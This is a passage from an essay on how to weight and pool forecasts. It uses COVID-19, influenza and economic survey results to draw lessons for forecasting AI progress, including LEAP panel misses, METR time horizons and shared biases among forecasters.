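For US deaths, a few teams were consistently good, and the weighted median beat the unweighted one in nearly every week. For cases, weighting also helped for many months, largely because of one team's model. When that team stopped contributing in June 2021, much of the weight moved to the Karlen-pypm model.

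In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Much the same thing happened to another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Both times, the model that had predicted the rise was receiving more weight just as its accuracy collapsed.

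Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. For cases, even a perfect record of last week would therefore have been a poor guide to this week, so slow reaction was only part of the problem.

The researchers think deaths were easier to forecast because cases rise before deaths do. The best models of deaths used case data and could often predict a change of direction. Cases had no equally reliable early signal, so the teams with the best records were often just extending the latest trend, and their records were good mostly because the trend had not yet turned.

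Some AI questions resemble forecasts of deaths, in that a forecaster who follows early signs such as chip orders could build a record that remains a good guide after the trend breaks. Forecasting the date of AGI seems more like forecasting cases. Someone who has been right for two years about a steepening trend may understand why it steepened, or may just have kept extending it.

The comparison with epidemics is too harsh in one respect, because Delta's rise lasted only weeks, while AI's faster trend has lasted more than two years. That gives the people who expected the faster trend longer to be right. But AI questions resolve much more slowly. A window of 12 quarterly questions covers three years, which is longer than the time since the trend accelerated in April 2024.

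The European failure probably had a different cause. About half of the models covered only a few countries, so picking the ten best teams overall left some countries with very few forecasts. AI forecasts have similar gaps because hardly any forecasters answer every question. Even when weights look well spread across the whole panel, two or three people may hold nearly all the weight on a particular question.

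The unweighted median also protected the Hub from bad data. In February 2021, Ohio's figures showed a large spike in deaths that officials later redistributed across earlier dates. Some models treated the spike as a real change, and the teams' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. An unweighted mean occasionally failed badly in such weeks. Removing extreme forecasts is risky too, because at times only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth.

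### Three flu seasons

A CDC-led study of influenza shows how hard it is to choose the right weighting method in advance. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza hospital admissions* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested six weighted pools of forecasts from about 30 teams. Each pool used a weighted median or a weighted mean, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows each pool's error for national hospital admissions relative to that of the unweighted median, so a number below 1 means the weights helped.

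| Weighted pool | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, two weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, four weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, six weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, two weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, four weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, six weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In every season, at least one weighted pool beat the unweighted median, but the best pool changed. The four-week median narrowly won the first season and was the worst of the six in the second. The six-week median won the second season and was the worst in the third, when admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. These results show that a small advantage over the unweighted median in one season is a weak reason to expect one in the next, though three seasons are too few to show that pools that do well in one season tend to do badly in the next.

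The two-week pools did better on individual states, where both beat the unweighted median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. One likely reason is that two weeks of forecasts for dozens of states provide far more results than two weeks of national totals. A short window can adapt to a break without becoming too noisy if enough questions resolve within it, but in AI forecasting too few do. Frutos and colleagues still think the unweighted median may be the better choice until one weighted method consistently does well.

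### European forecasts before and after 2020

The European Central Bank's survey allows a cleaner test of how old weights perform in new conditions. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022) used 34 forecasters from the survey who had long records of predicting growth, inflation and unemployment one and two years ahead. It tested weights first on 2017–2019 and then on 2020–2021. The second test used weights learned only from data up to the end of 2019.

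They varied how the method learned the weights for these six forecasts. One version treated each forecast separately. Another partly shared the weights across forecasts, on the theory that someone good at predicting growth may also be good at predicting inflation. Both versions pulled the weights toward equality, either by a fixed amount or by an amount chosen using past data. The table shows the average squared error relative to equal weights.

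| Learned weights | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, fixed pull | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Partly shared, fixed pull | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Separate, chosen pull | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Partly shared, chosen pull | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Before the pandemic, the better versions reduced squared error by 14–20%, though results for individual forecasts varied widely, from 58% lower error than equal weights to 56% higher in the last row. After 2019, the average gain nearly vanished, and partly shared weights beat equal weights in only about half the cases. Thompson and colleagues suspect a structural break and recommend equal weights until more data from the new period are available.

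The best forecasters may still have had an advantage in 2020–2021, despite these results. Nobody taking part in 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic, so they all made large errors in the same direction, which no choice of weights could remove. Suppose learned weights still cut the ordinary part of the squared error from 1 to 0.8, but the pandemic added 6 to each pool's error. The ratio would be 6.8 to 7, or 0.97, the same as in the last two rows. The old records may have remained as informative as before about the ordinary part of the error, but that part had become a small share of the total.

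The old weights did little damage. In all but the first row, they were on average no worse than equal weights, even through one of the sharpest economic shocks on record. The COVID-19 case forecasts would suggest more damage. The survey's weights came from up to 20 years of results, whereas the Hub's came from 12 weeks and could shift toward whichever model had just been accurate.

### Records worth using

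Weights based on past accuracy are most likely to remain useful after a break if the record comes from questions similar to the one being forecast. Even closely related subjects can differ too much to share weights. When Thompson and colleagues forced growth, inflation and unemployment to share one set of weights, the squared error of the two-year forecasts fell by about 15% for growth and inflation but rose by about 40% for unemployment. Partial sharing avoids most of this risk because each question can keep its own weights if the data support them. For AI, an analyst could share records across benchmarks but give them much less influence on questions about economic growth or the date of AGI.

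It would also help to know how forecasters did in earlier breaks. For models with a long history, Ray and colleagues think the most promising improvement is to make the weights depend on current conditions, much as Elliott and Timmermann's regime weights do. Researchers have weighted influenza models this way, using several years of data. AI forecasters' records don't yet include a slowdown, so weighting by those records can favor people who always expect more progress. We can at least use the XPT's hydrogen and carbon-capture questions to see who expects too much, though in another field.

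A forecaster's record on trend breaks has to include the periods without a break. Suppose progress speeds up in one quarter out of ten. One forecaster gives a speed-up a 50% chance every quarter. Another gives it 50% in the quarter when it happens and 10% in the other nine. They tie on the quarter with the speed-up, but over all ten quarters the first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.034 (lower is better).

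Keeping the weights close to equal is the remedy that needs the least data. In the European survey, separate weights produced a loss of 6% before the pandemic and 5% after it. When the method also set how strongly to pull those weights toward equality, the losses became gains of 16% and 3%.

The COVID-19 Hub got a similar benefit from limiting how much weight any one team could have. Limits of 20% or 30% greatly reduced the error in forecasts of cases, mostly near the peaks. A limit of 10%, which amounts to equal weights for the top ten teams, did not help. The researchers tested these limits on forecasts that had already resolved, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Still, the Hub adopted the 30% limit in January 2022.

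Limiting each forecaster's weight is especially valuable when using a weighted median. Once one forecaster has more than half of the weight, the weighted median is essentially that person's forecast, and the other forecasts no longer protect against a large mistake in it.

The choice of weights may still make little difference to the answer. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The table shows the two forecasts pooled with the weights calculated earlier from the four AI outcomes.

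| Weight on the experts | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% (equal weights) | 5.0% |
| 62% (halfway between equal and learned) | 6.0% |
| 74% (four outcomes counted as one) | 6.9% |
| 98.5% (four outcomes counted separately) | 8.9% |

A weighted average of these two forecasts can't exceed 9%, however strongly the weights favor the experts. The experts get the higher weight because of a record in which they gave an average probability of 24.6% to four events that all happened.

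## Errors that all the forecasters share

A weighted average of forecasts always falls between the lowest and the highest, so no choice of weights can correct a mistake that every forecaster makes.

How much pooling can help depends on what the errors consist of. Let b be the part of the error that is the same for everybody on every question, such as a lasting tendency to expect slow progress. The rest varies from question to question with a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between two forecasters' errors in this varying part. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

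b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding forecasters shrinks only the last term. With b = 1, s = 1 and r = 0.3, going from one forecaster to 100 cuts the error from 2.0 to 1.31, and most of that drop comes from the first five, which bring it to 1.44. If b and r were both zero, 100 forecasters would cut the error from 1 to 0.01. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments.

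Disagreement among forecasters doesn't reveal an error they all share. The variance between forecasters on a question is (1 − r)s², or 0.7 in the example, and averaging removes this part. The other 1.3 comes from the shared error and can't be measured until the question resolves, so a panel can agree closely and still be far off.

### LEAP's record so far

LEAP's organizers tried to prevent the more ordinary causes of bad forecasts. In the first three surveys, the panel included 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists answer five or six questions a month, know the resolution criteria in advance, and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

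Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Experts working at leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so an analyst would have gained little by favoring one kind over another.

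The table compares some of the panel's median forecasts with what has happened since. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is the programming test mentioned earlier.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Already reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by end of 2025 |
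| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |

The time horizon forecasts come from the survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the 3.1-hour result for Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. Any weighting of the three groups would have produced a pooled forecast between 3 and 3.5 hours.

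The other two misses are harder to measure than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Some of the later rise in scores may therefore come from corrections to the questions and answer keys, which no panelist could have predicted in 2025.

The programming test had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's report. The best models had solved one each when the survey opened, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A model that solves five out of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question was also about the best score by any model, so lucky runs push the answer up. Experts probably underestimated progress, but the size of their error is very uncertain.

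In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, had been more bullish than most but still expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

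A comparison made before the deadline, though, is biased toward finding forecasts that were too low. A forecast of a record is clearly too low as soon as AI passes it, but nobody can be sure it is too high until the deadline. If half of a panel's forecasts for 2030 will prove too low and half too high, all the misses visible in 2026 will be forecasts that were too low. LEAP's experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, and it is too early to say whether that was too optimistic.

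### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters were much further off about famous open problems. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that the median forecast was about 2054 in the same series' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

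The four-year difference between the surveys probably means little, because turning such answers into a single date requires several judgment calls about how to fit and combine them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). But it seems unlikely that different choices would have turned 2054 into 2026.

LEAP's question from August and September 2025 was easier to satisfy because it also counted AI that "substantially assists" in a solution. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers.

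Many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for the first two dates almost exactly match these figures, which ignore AI progress. The match doesn't prove that the typical panelist reasoned this way. Some forecasts were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which many panelists thought almost ruled out 2027 and 2030 however good AI became.

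A quarter of the experts on the panel avoided this error and gave the event at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Many with high forecasts cited a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published a solution to that problem a year later. Weighting whole groups differently would have changed almost nothing. Giving more weight to these individuals would have helped, but it was hard to know in 2025 which experts deserved it.

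### Why so many forecasts were too low

The time horizon forecasts suggest that the forecasters erred because they were still using the old trend. The experts expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run trend since 2019. The superforecasters' forecast implies nearly the same pace, and the public's a slightly slower one. METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

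Todd traces many of his early errors to averaging two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over 21 months, a time horizon grows eightfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every three and a half. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 23-fold, which is off by a factor of 2.8 whether the fast trend continues or the old one returns.

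This was a reasonable hedge. But if all the forecasters hedge in the same way, they will all be wrong in the same direction whichever trend holds. In hindsight, their shared error looks like a bias toward slow progress (b in the formula), even if it was one unlucky draw of the correlated part.

Forecasters can also misread a benchmark score, which usually follows an S-curve as AI improves. Todd admits underrating how much this matters, since when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The table shows a score that rises from 2% to 4% in the first half-year, then either gains two points every half-year or keeps climbing the S-curve at a steady pace.

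| Years after the first score | Two points every half-year | Steady progress on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 12% | 42% |
| 3.5 | 16% | 75% |

The S-curve isn't always a reliable guide either. Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Some of them expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, to approach 90% because benchmark scores tend to near the maximum quickly once they start climbing, but the best score reached 81%.

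Forecasters can also share an error because survey organizers give them all the same starting numbers. LEAP's organizers told panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours in late 2024, a figure from an early draft of a study. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters expected the 2% to double to 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If 4.1% is the right starting point, AI use grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated the growth and their forecasts were too low because they started from 2%.

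The survey that Epoch AI describes had a similar error in its revenue forecasts. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organizers had given forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that newer figure would have given only about $19 billion, so the outdated baseline explains just part of the error.

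### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would do 90% of US coding within six months, which one LEAP panelist called "a fantastic dud". Todd suggests, as a rough conversion, that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

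It isn't clear how to apply this to longer forecasts. If the leaders' dates are up to a year too early, an event they expect in three years will take at most four. If they underestimate the wait by up to a factor of three, it could take as long as nine years.

Ordinary forecasters can also be too optimistic. Fifteen people answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 66%. The outcome was 41%, one point above what Epoch AI's 421 forecasters had expected. LEAP's public sample, answering months later with more recent scores available, expected 27%. An error shared by one crowd may be absent or reversed in another, so a pool benefits more from adding a different kind of forecaster than from adding more of the same kind.

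Adding forecasters because they were famously right is a poor way to find that variety. Todd names Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's wave of mathematical results. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But Schmidt's forecast stands out because it came true. Suppose 200 public figures each pick a year at random between 2026 and 2045 for some breakthrough. Whichever of those years it happens in, about ten of them will have picked it. To tell whether a forecaster has skill, someone would have to collect all of that person's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

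Older surveys don't show a constant bias either. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded in 2023 that they had got the pace about right overall. Language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 then surprised researchers, superforecasters and most other people, according to a forum post that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped draft. So forecasts of language models were already too low before the 2024 break.

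### Shifting the whole pool

If past forecasts were too low, an analyst can raise the next ones by the same amount. This adjusts for the shared bias directly, which weighting the forecasters differently can't do. But the past error also contains luck, and the bias may change. The next table uses the earlier example of 100 forecasters (b = 1, s = 1, r = 0.3). The analyst sees the pool's error on one question and shifts the next forecast by none, half or all of it. The entries are expected squared errors (lower is better).

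| Bias on the next question | No shift | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.31 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gone | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| Reversed | 1.31 | 2.63 | 4.61 |

Making half the shift gives nearly all the benefit and does much less harm if the bias changes. If the bias can only stay the same or reverse, the full shift is worth making when the chance of a reversal is below about one in six, and half the shift is worth making when that chance is below about one in three. Using more past questions would reduce the effect of luck, but only if each question provides separate evidence.

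Since 2024, this correction would usually have improved LEAP's forecasts. By January 2026, an analyst could see that the panel had underestimated the programming scores, and raising its April forecast of the time horizon would have moved it in the right direction. After a slowdown, the same correction would make forecasts worse. Suppose a panel assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but they actually double every four. After a year its forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4, so the analyst multiplies the next one by 2.4. If the doubling time has meanwhile returned to seven months, the uncorrected forecast would have been right, and the corrected one is 2.4 times too high.

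Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and an analyst who adjusts for an error they have already fixed corrects it twice. If the panel in this example switches to four-month doublings by itself, the correction makes its forecast 2.4 times too high even if the fast trend continues. If the trend slows as well, the forecast is nearly six times too high. Todd had corrected both the averaging of trends and the misreading of scores by the end of 2025. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, and its experts raised theirs from 7.9 to 8.1, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. But both groups' time horizon forecasts still followed the old trend, so an analyst couldn't have assumed that they had fully adjusted.

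Errors on one subject also may not carry over to another. The survey that Epoch AI analyzed included four benchmarks scored in percentages, and the median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. The table shows how shifting each forecast by the average error on the other three benchmarks would have turned out.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | After the shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 99% | 81% |
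| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 49% | 41% |

The shift would have increased the typical error from 12 points to 14. On SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was already too high, it would have increased the error from 7 points to 18. It would also have made a nearly perfect forecast of FrontierMath worse. Four benchmarks from one year are a small test, but they show how a correction can fail even when forecasts are too low on average.

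An analyst can often do better by asking about the assumption behind a low forecast than by adjusting the number. In April 2026, for example, LEAP could have told panelists that a forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling every seven months, and that METR's recent estimate of the doubling time was 131 days. Panelists who expected a slowdown could have kept their forecasts, while those who had used the old trend could have changed them. Those who had already switched to the faster trend would have had nothing to change, so the same error would not have been corrected twice.

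## Do the forecasts measure the same thing?

Asking forecasters about their assumptions may also reveal that they are predicting different things. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a benchmark of eight-hour software tasks next year, and another gives a 10% chance that AI will reliably do eight hours of a real programmer's work. Both forecasts could be right. Their average, 45%, doesn't estimate the probability of either event, so no outcome could show whether it was accurate.

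### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff. In November 2026, Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with the time horizon implied by the same models' ECI scores. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also estimated that the best models anywhere should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively. Naam concludes that forecasts based on time horizons badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

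The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR's highest published 80% horizon in May was 3.1 hours, for Anthropic's Mythos. That is about 16 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but the comparison still mixes two companies and two dates. If Anthropic is well ahead, as some of Naam's critics suggest, part of the gap is due to the company rather than to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

Naam's OpenAI data come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In September, an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated research intern, able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 12-minute figure for OpenAI's agents, because the intern's tasks are well defined and a human directs the work, while the 12-minute figure covers whatever researchers asked for and requires 80% success.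 The required success rate alone makes a large difference. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, roughly ten times their 80% horizon.

The companies' data also differ from METR's in how they define tasks, task length and success. METR pays software engineers to do most of its tasks, times them, and scores the AI's work with a program. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It counted a task as a success even if the researcher had to step in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's agents work alone, so this difference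 makes OpenAI's agents look better by comparison. From the description in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the November figure of 46% seems to cover only work done without human help. A trend line through the September and November reports would therefore probably mix two definitions of success.

Other differences make the agents look worse in the companies' data. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain that METR's original tasks need much less context than typical work in the middle of a larger project, and that people had completed every task at least once. Researchers' real requests can be vague or impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible at every task length, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

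The agents' overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If researchers delegated four checks for every coding task, the agents would succeed 68% of the time. If researchers then came to trust the agents more and delegated equal numbers of each, the success rate would drop to 52%, even though the agents hadn't changed. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more complex work over time. That shift could explain part of the slow growth that Naam found between June and October, though nobody has shown how much.

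Context, vague requests and mistakes are also part of real work, so these replies don't make the gap disappear. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean AI can be left alone with 27 hours of ordinary research. It is weaker evidence about when AI will reach a given level. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but grow as fast, they are about five doublings behind. That is a delay of 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or almost three years at the older pace of seven months. Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, which is more serious because the delay would then keep getting longer.

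### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes more open-ended work than its earlier tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

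Reinforcement learning is harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction than for programming or math, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Progress could therefore slow on one kind of task while speeding up on the other, and forecasters who followed different kinds would appear to disagree about AI as a whole.

AI may still be improving at judgment despite the weak results. According to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But these two ratings aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, many of which rely on judgment, so the time horizon on software tasks measures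 only part of what an AGI forecast covers.

### When equal steps are not equal

Even on software tasks, the same increase in time horizon can mean different things at different points on the scale. METR assumes that each doubling of task length reduces an AI's log odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. If p is the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes, their simpler model is

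log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t),

where α is the AI's ability, β is a slope that all the AIs share and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose any curve that never falls. The best-fitting one is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. They also fitted a more elaborate model that allows for related tasks being similarly hard. Both models predicted results on new groups of tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they tried, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

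Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Suppose an AI's ability rises steadily, and its horizon doubles every two months on the flat stretch and every six months above it. The first tenfold increase takes about seven months and the second about 20. A forecaster who assumed two-month doublings would continue past 30 minutes would predict the five-hour horizon about 13 months too early. The later data would look like a slowdown, even though the AI's ability had kept rising at the same rate.

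METR's published trend mostly avoids this problem, by coincidence. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability α instead of its corrected time horizon, the points almost exactly matched METR's original estimates (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line seems to track ability well even where its time estimates are wrong. The corrections were largest for AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest AIs. The flat stretch is therefore unlikely to explain the recent acceleration, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

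The risk is greater for forecasts that go beyond the data. METR's tasks in that dataset take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether f stays straight after that. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, a time horizon of one working year, is more than 60 times as long. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could rise sharply without any break in the ability trend, and if they are much more difficult, it could stall.

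Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that equal steps on any scale represent equal gains in capability. METR's time-horizon estimate more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If each added minute were the same gain in capability, that release would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. The ECI avoids this absurd result, but its steps are even partly because Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark follows an S-curve. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where nobody can say whether going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

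This also weakens the evidence for trend breaks. The ECI and time horizons both accelerated in 2024, but Lewis argues that this could be a shared artifact rather than independent confirmation, partly because people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. People can still forecast the scores without a true scale. A forecast that METR will report an 80% horizon of eight hours by a certain date is right or wrong whatever an hour on that scale means. The missing scale becomes a problem when someone treats that forecast as one about general capability.

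### Two surveys with confusing answers

The wording of a question can create the same kind of mismatch among people answering the same survey. In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers pointed out that panelists had predicted a vote share.

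Two panelists could give that answer for very different reasons. One may be certain that progress will be a borderline case, which 23% of the panel will call rapid. The other may see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first panelist sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress, while the second sees a 23% chance. The question does have the advantage that the panel's vote will produce a definite answer, so accuracy can be rewarded. LEAP's AGI question keeps that advantage and avoids the ambiguity by asking for the probability that most of the panel will agree.

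Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows a much larger effect. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This gap makes little sense if an occupation is a set of tasks, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The respondents may have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, or found it easier to imagine obstacles when they pictured a particular job. Averaging the two dates gives about 2081, which isn't a forecast for either tasks or occupations.

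Even when surveys define an event identically, the way they ask for answers can change the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two formats. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. An analyst should therefore also check how each survey collected its answers before pooling them.

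### Restating the forecasts before pooling

The remedy is to choose one quantity that will have a definite answer, restate each forecast as a claim about it, and pool only the forecasts that can be restated this way. "AI will do a day's work by 2028" is too vague. "METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours by the end of 2027" is nearly specific enough, but it should also name the version of the task suite, because METR's January 2026 revision showed how much new tasks can move the estimates. It also matters whose times define task length. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR times experienced contractors, some of whom could use AI, while the WeirdML version uses a hypothetical typical AI researcher working without it.

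An analyst can convert some forecasts of other quantities into forecasts of the chosen one. A conversion is trustworthy if it has correctly predicted results that weren't used to fit it, over the range where the analyst wants to apply it. The table shows how this might work if the chosen quantity is METR's 80% horizon.

| Forecast | Basis for a conversion | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | METR estimates both for the same models | Convert |
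| ECI score | Many models have both measures | Convert within the measured range |
| Task length inside a company | Few models have comparable data | Leave unpooled |
| Date of AGI | None | Leave unpooled |

The forecast should also include the uncertainty of the conversion. If a conversion is typically wrong by a factor of two and horizons double every 3.6 months, the forecast date will typically be off by an additional 3.6 months. That is tolerable in a forecast for 2030 but not in one for next quarter.

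Growth rates are often easier to combine than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if experienced people tended to do the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule that out. Two forecasters who disagree about today's horizon may therefore still agree about its growth rate. An analyst can pool their growth rates and apply the result to one agreed starting point. This works only if both measures grow at the same rate, which Naam disputes.

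Forecasts can limit one another even if the analyst doesn't pool them. If one event can't happen without another, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any given date. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035, and thinks any AGI would have a time horizon of at least eight hours, must give that horizon at least a 30% chance by then. The answers about tasks and occupations fail this kind of check, and the best response is to ask the respondents what they meant.

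## One forecast pooled in several ways

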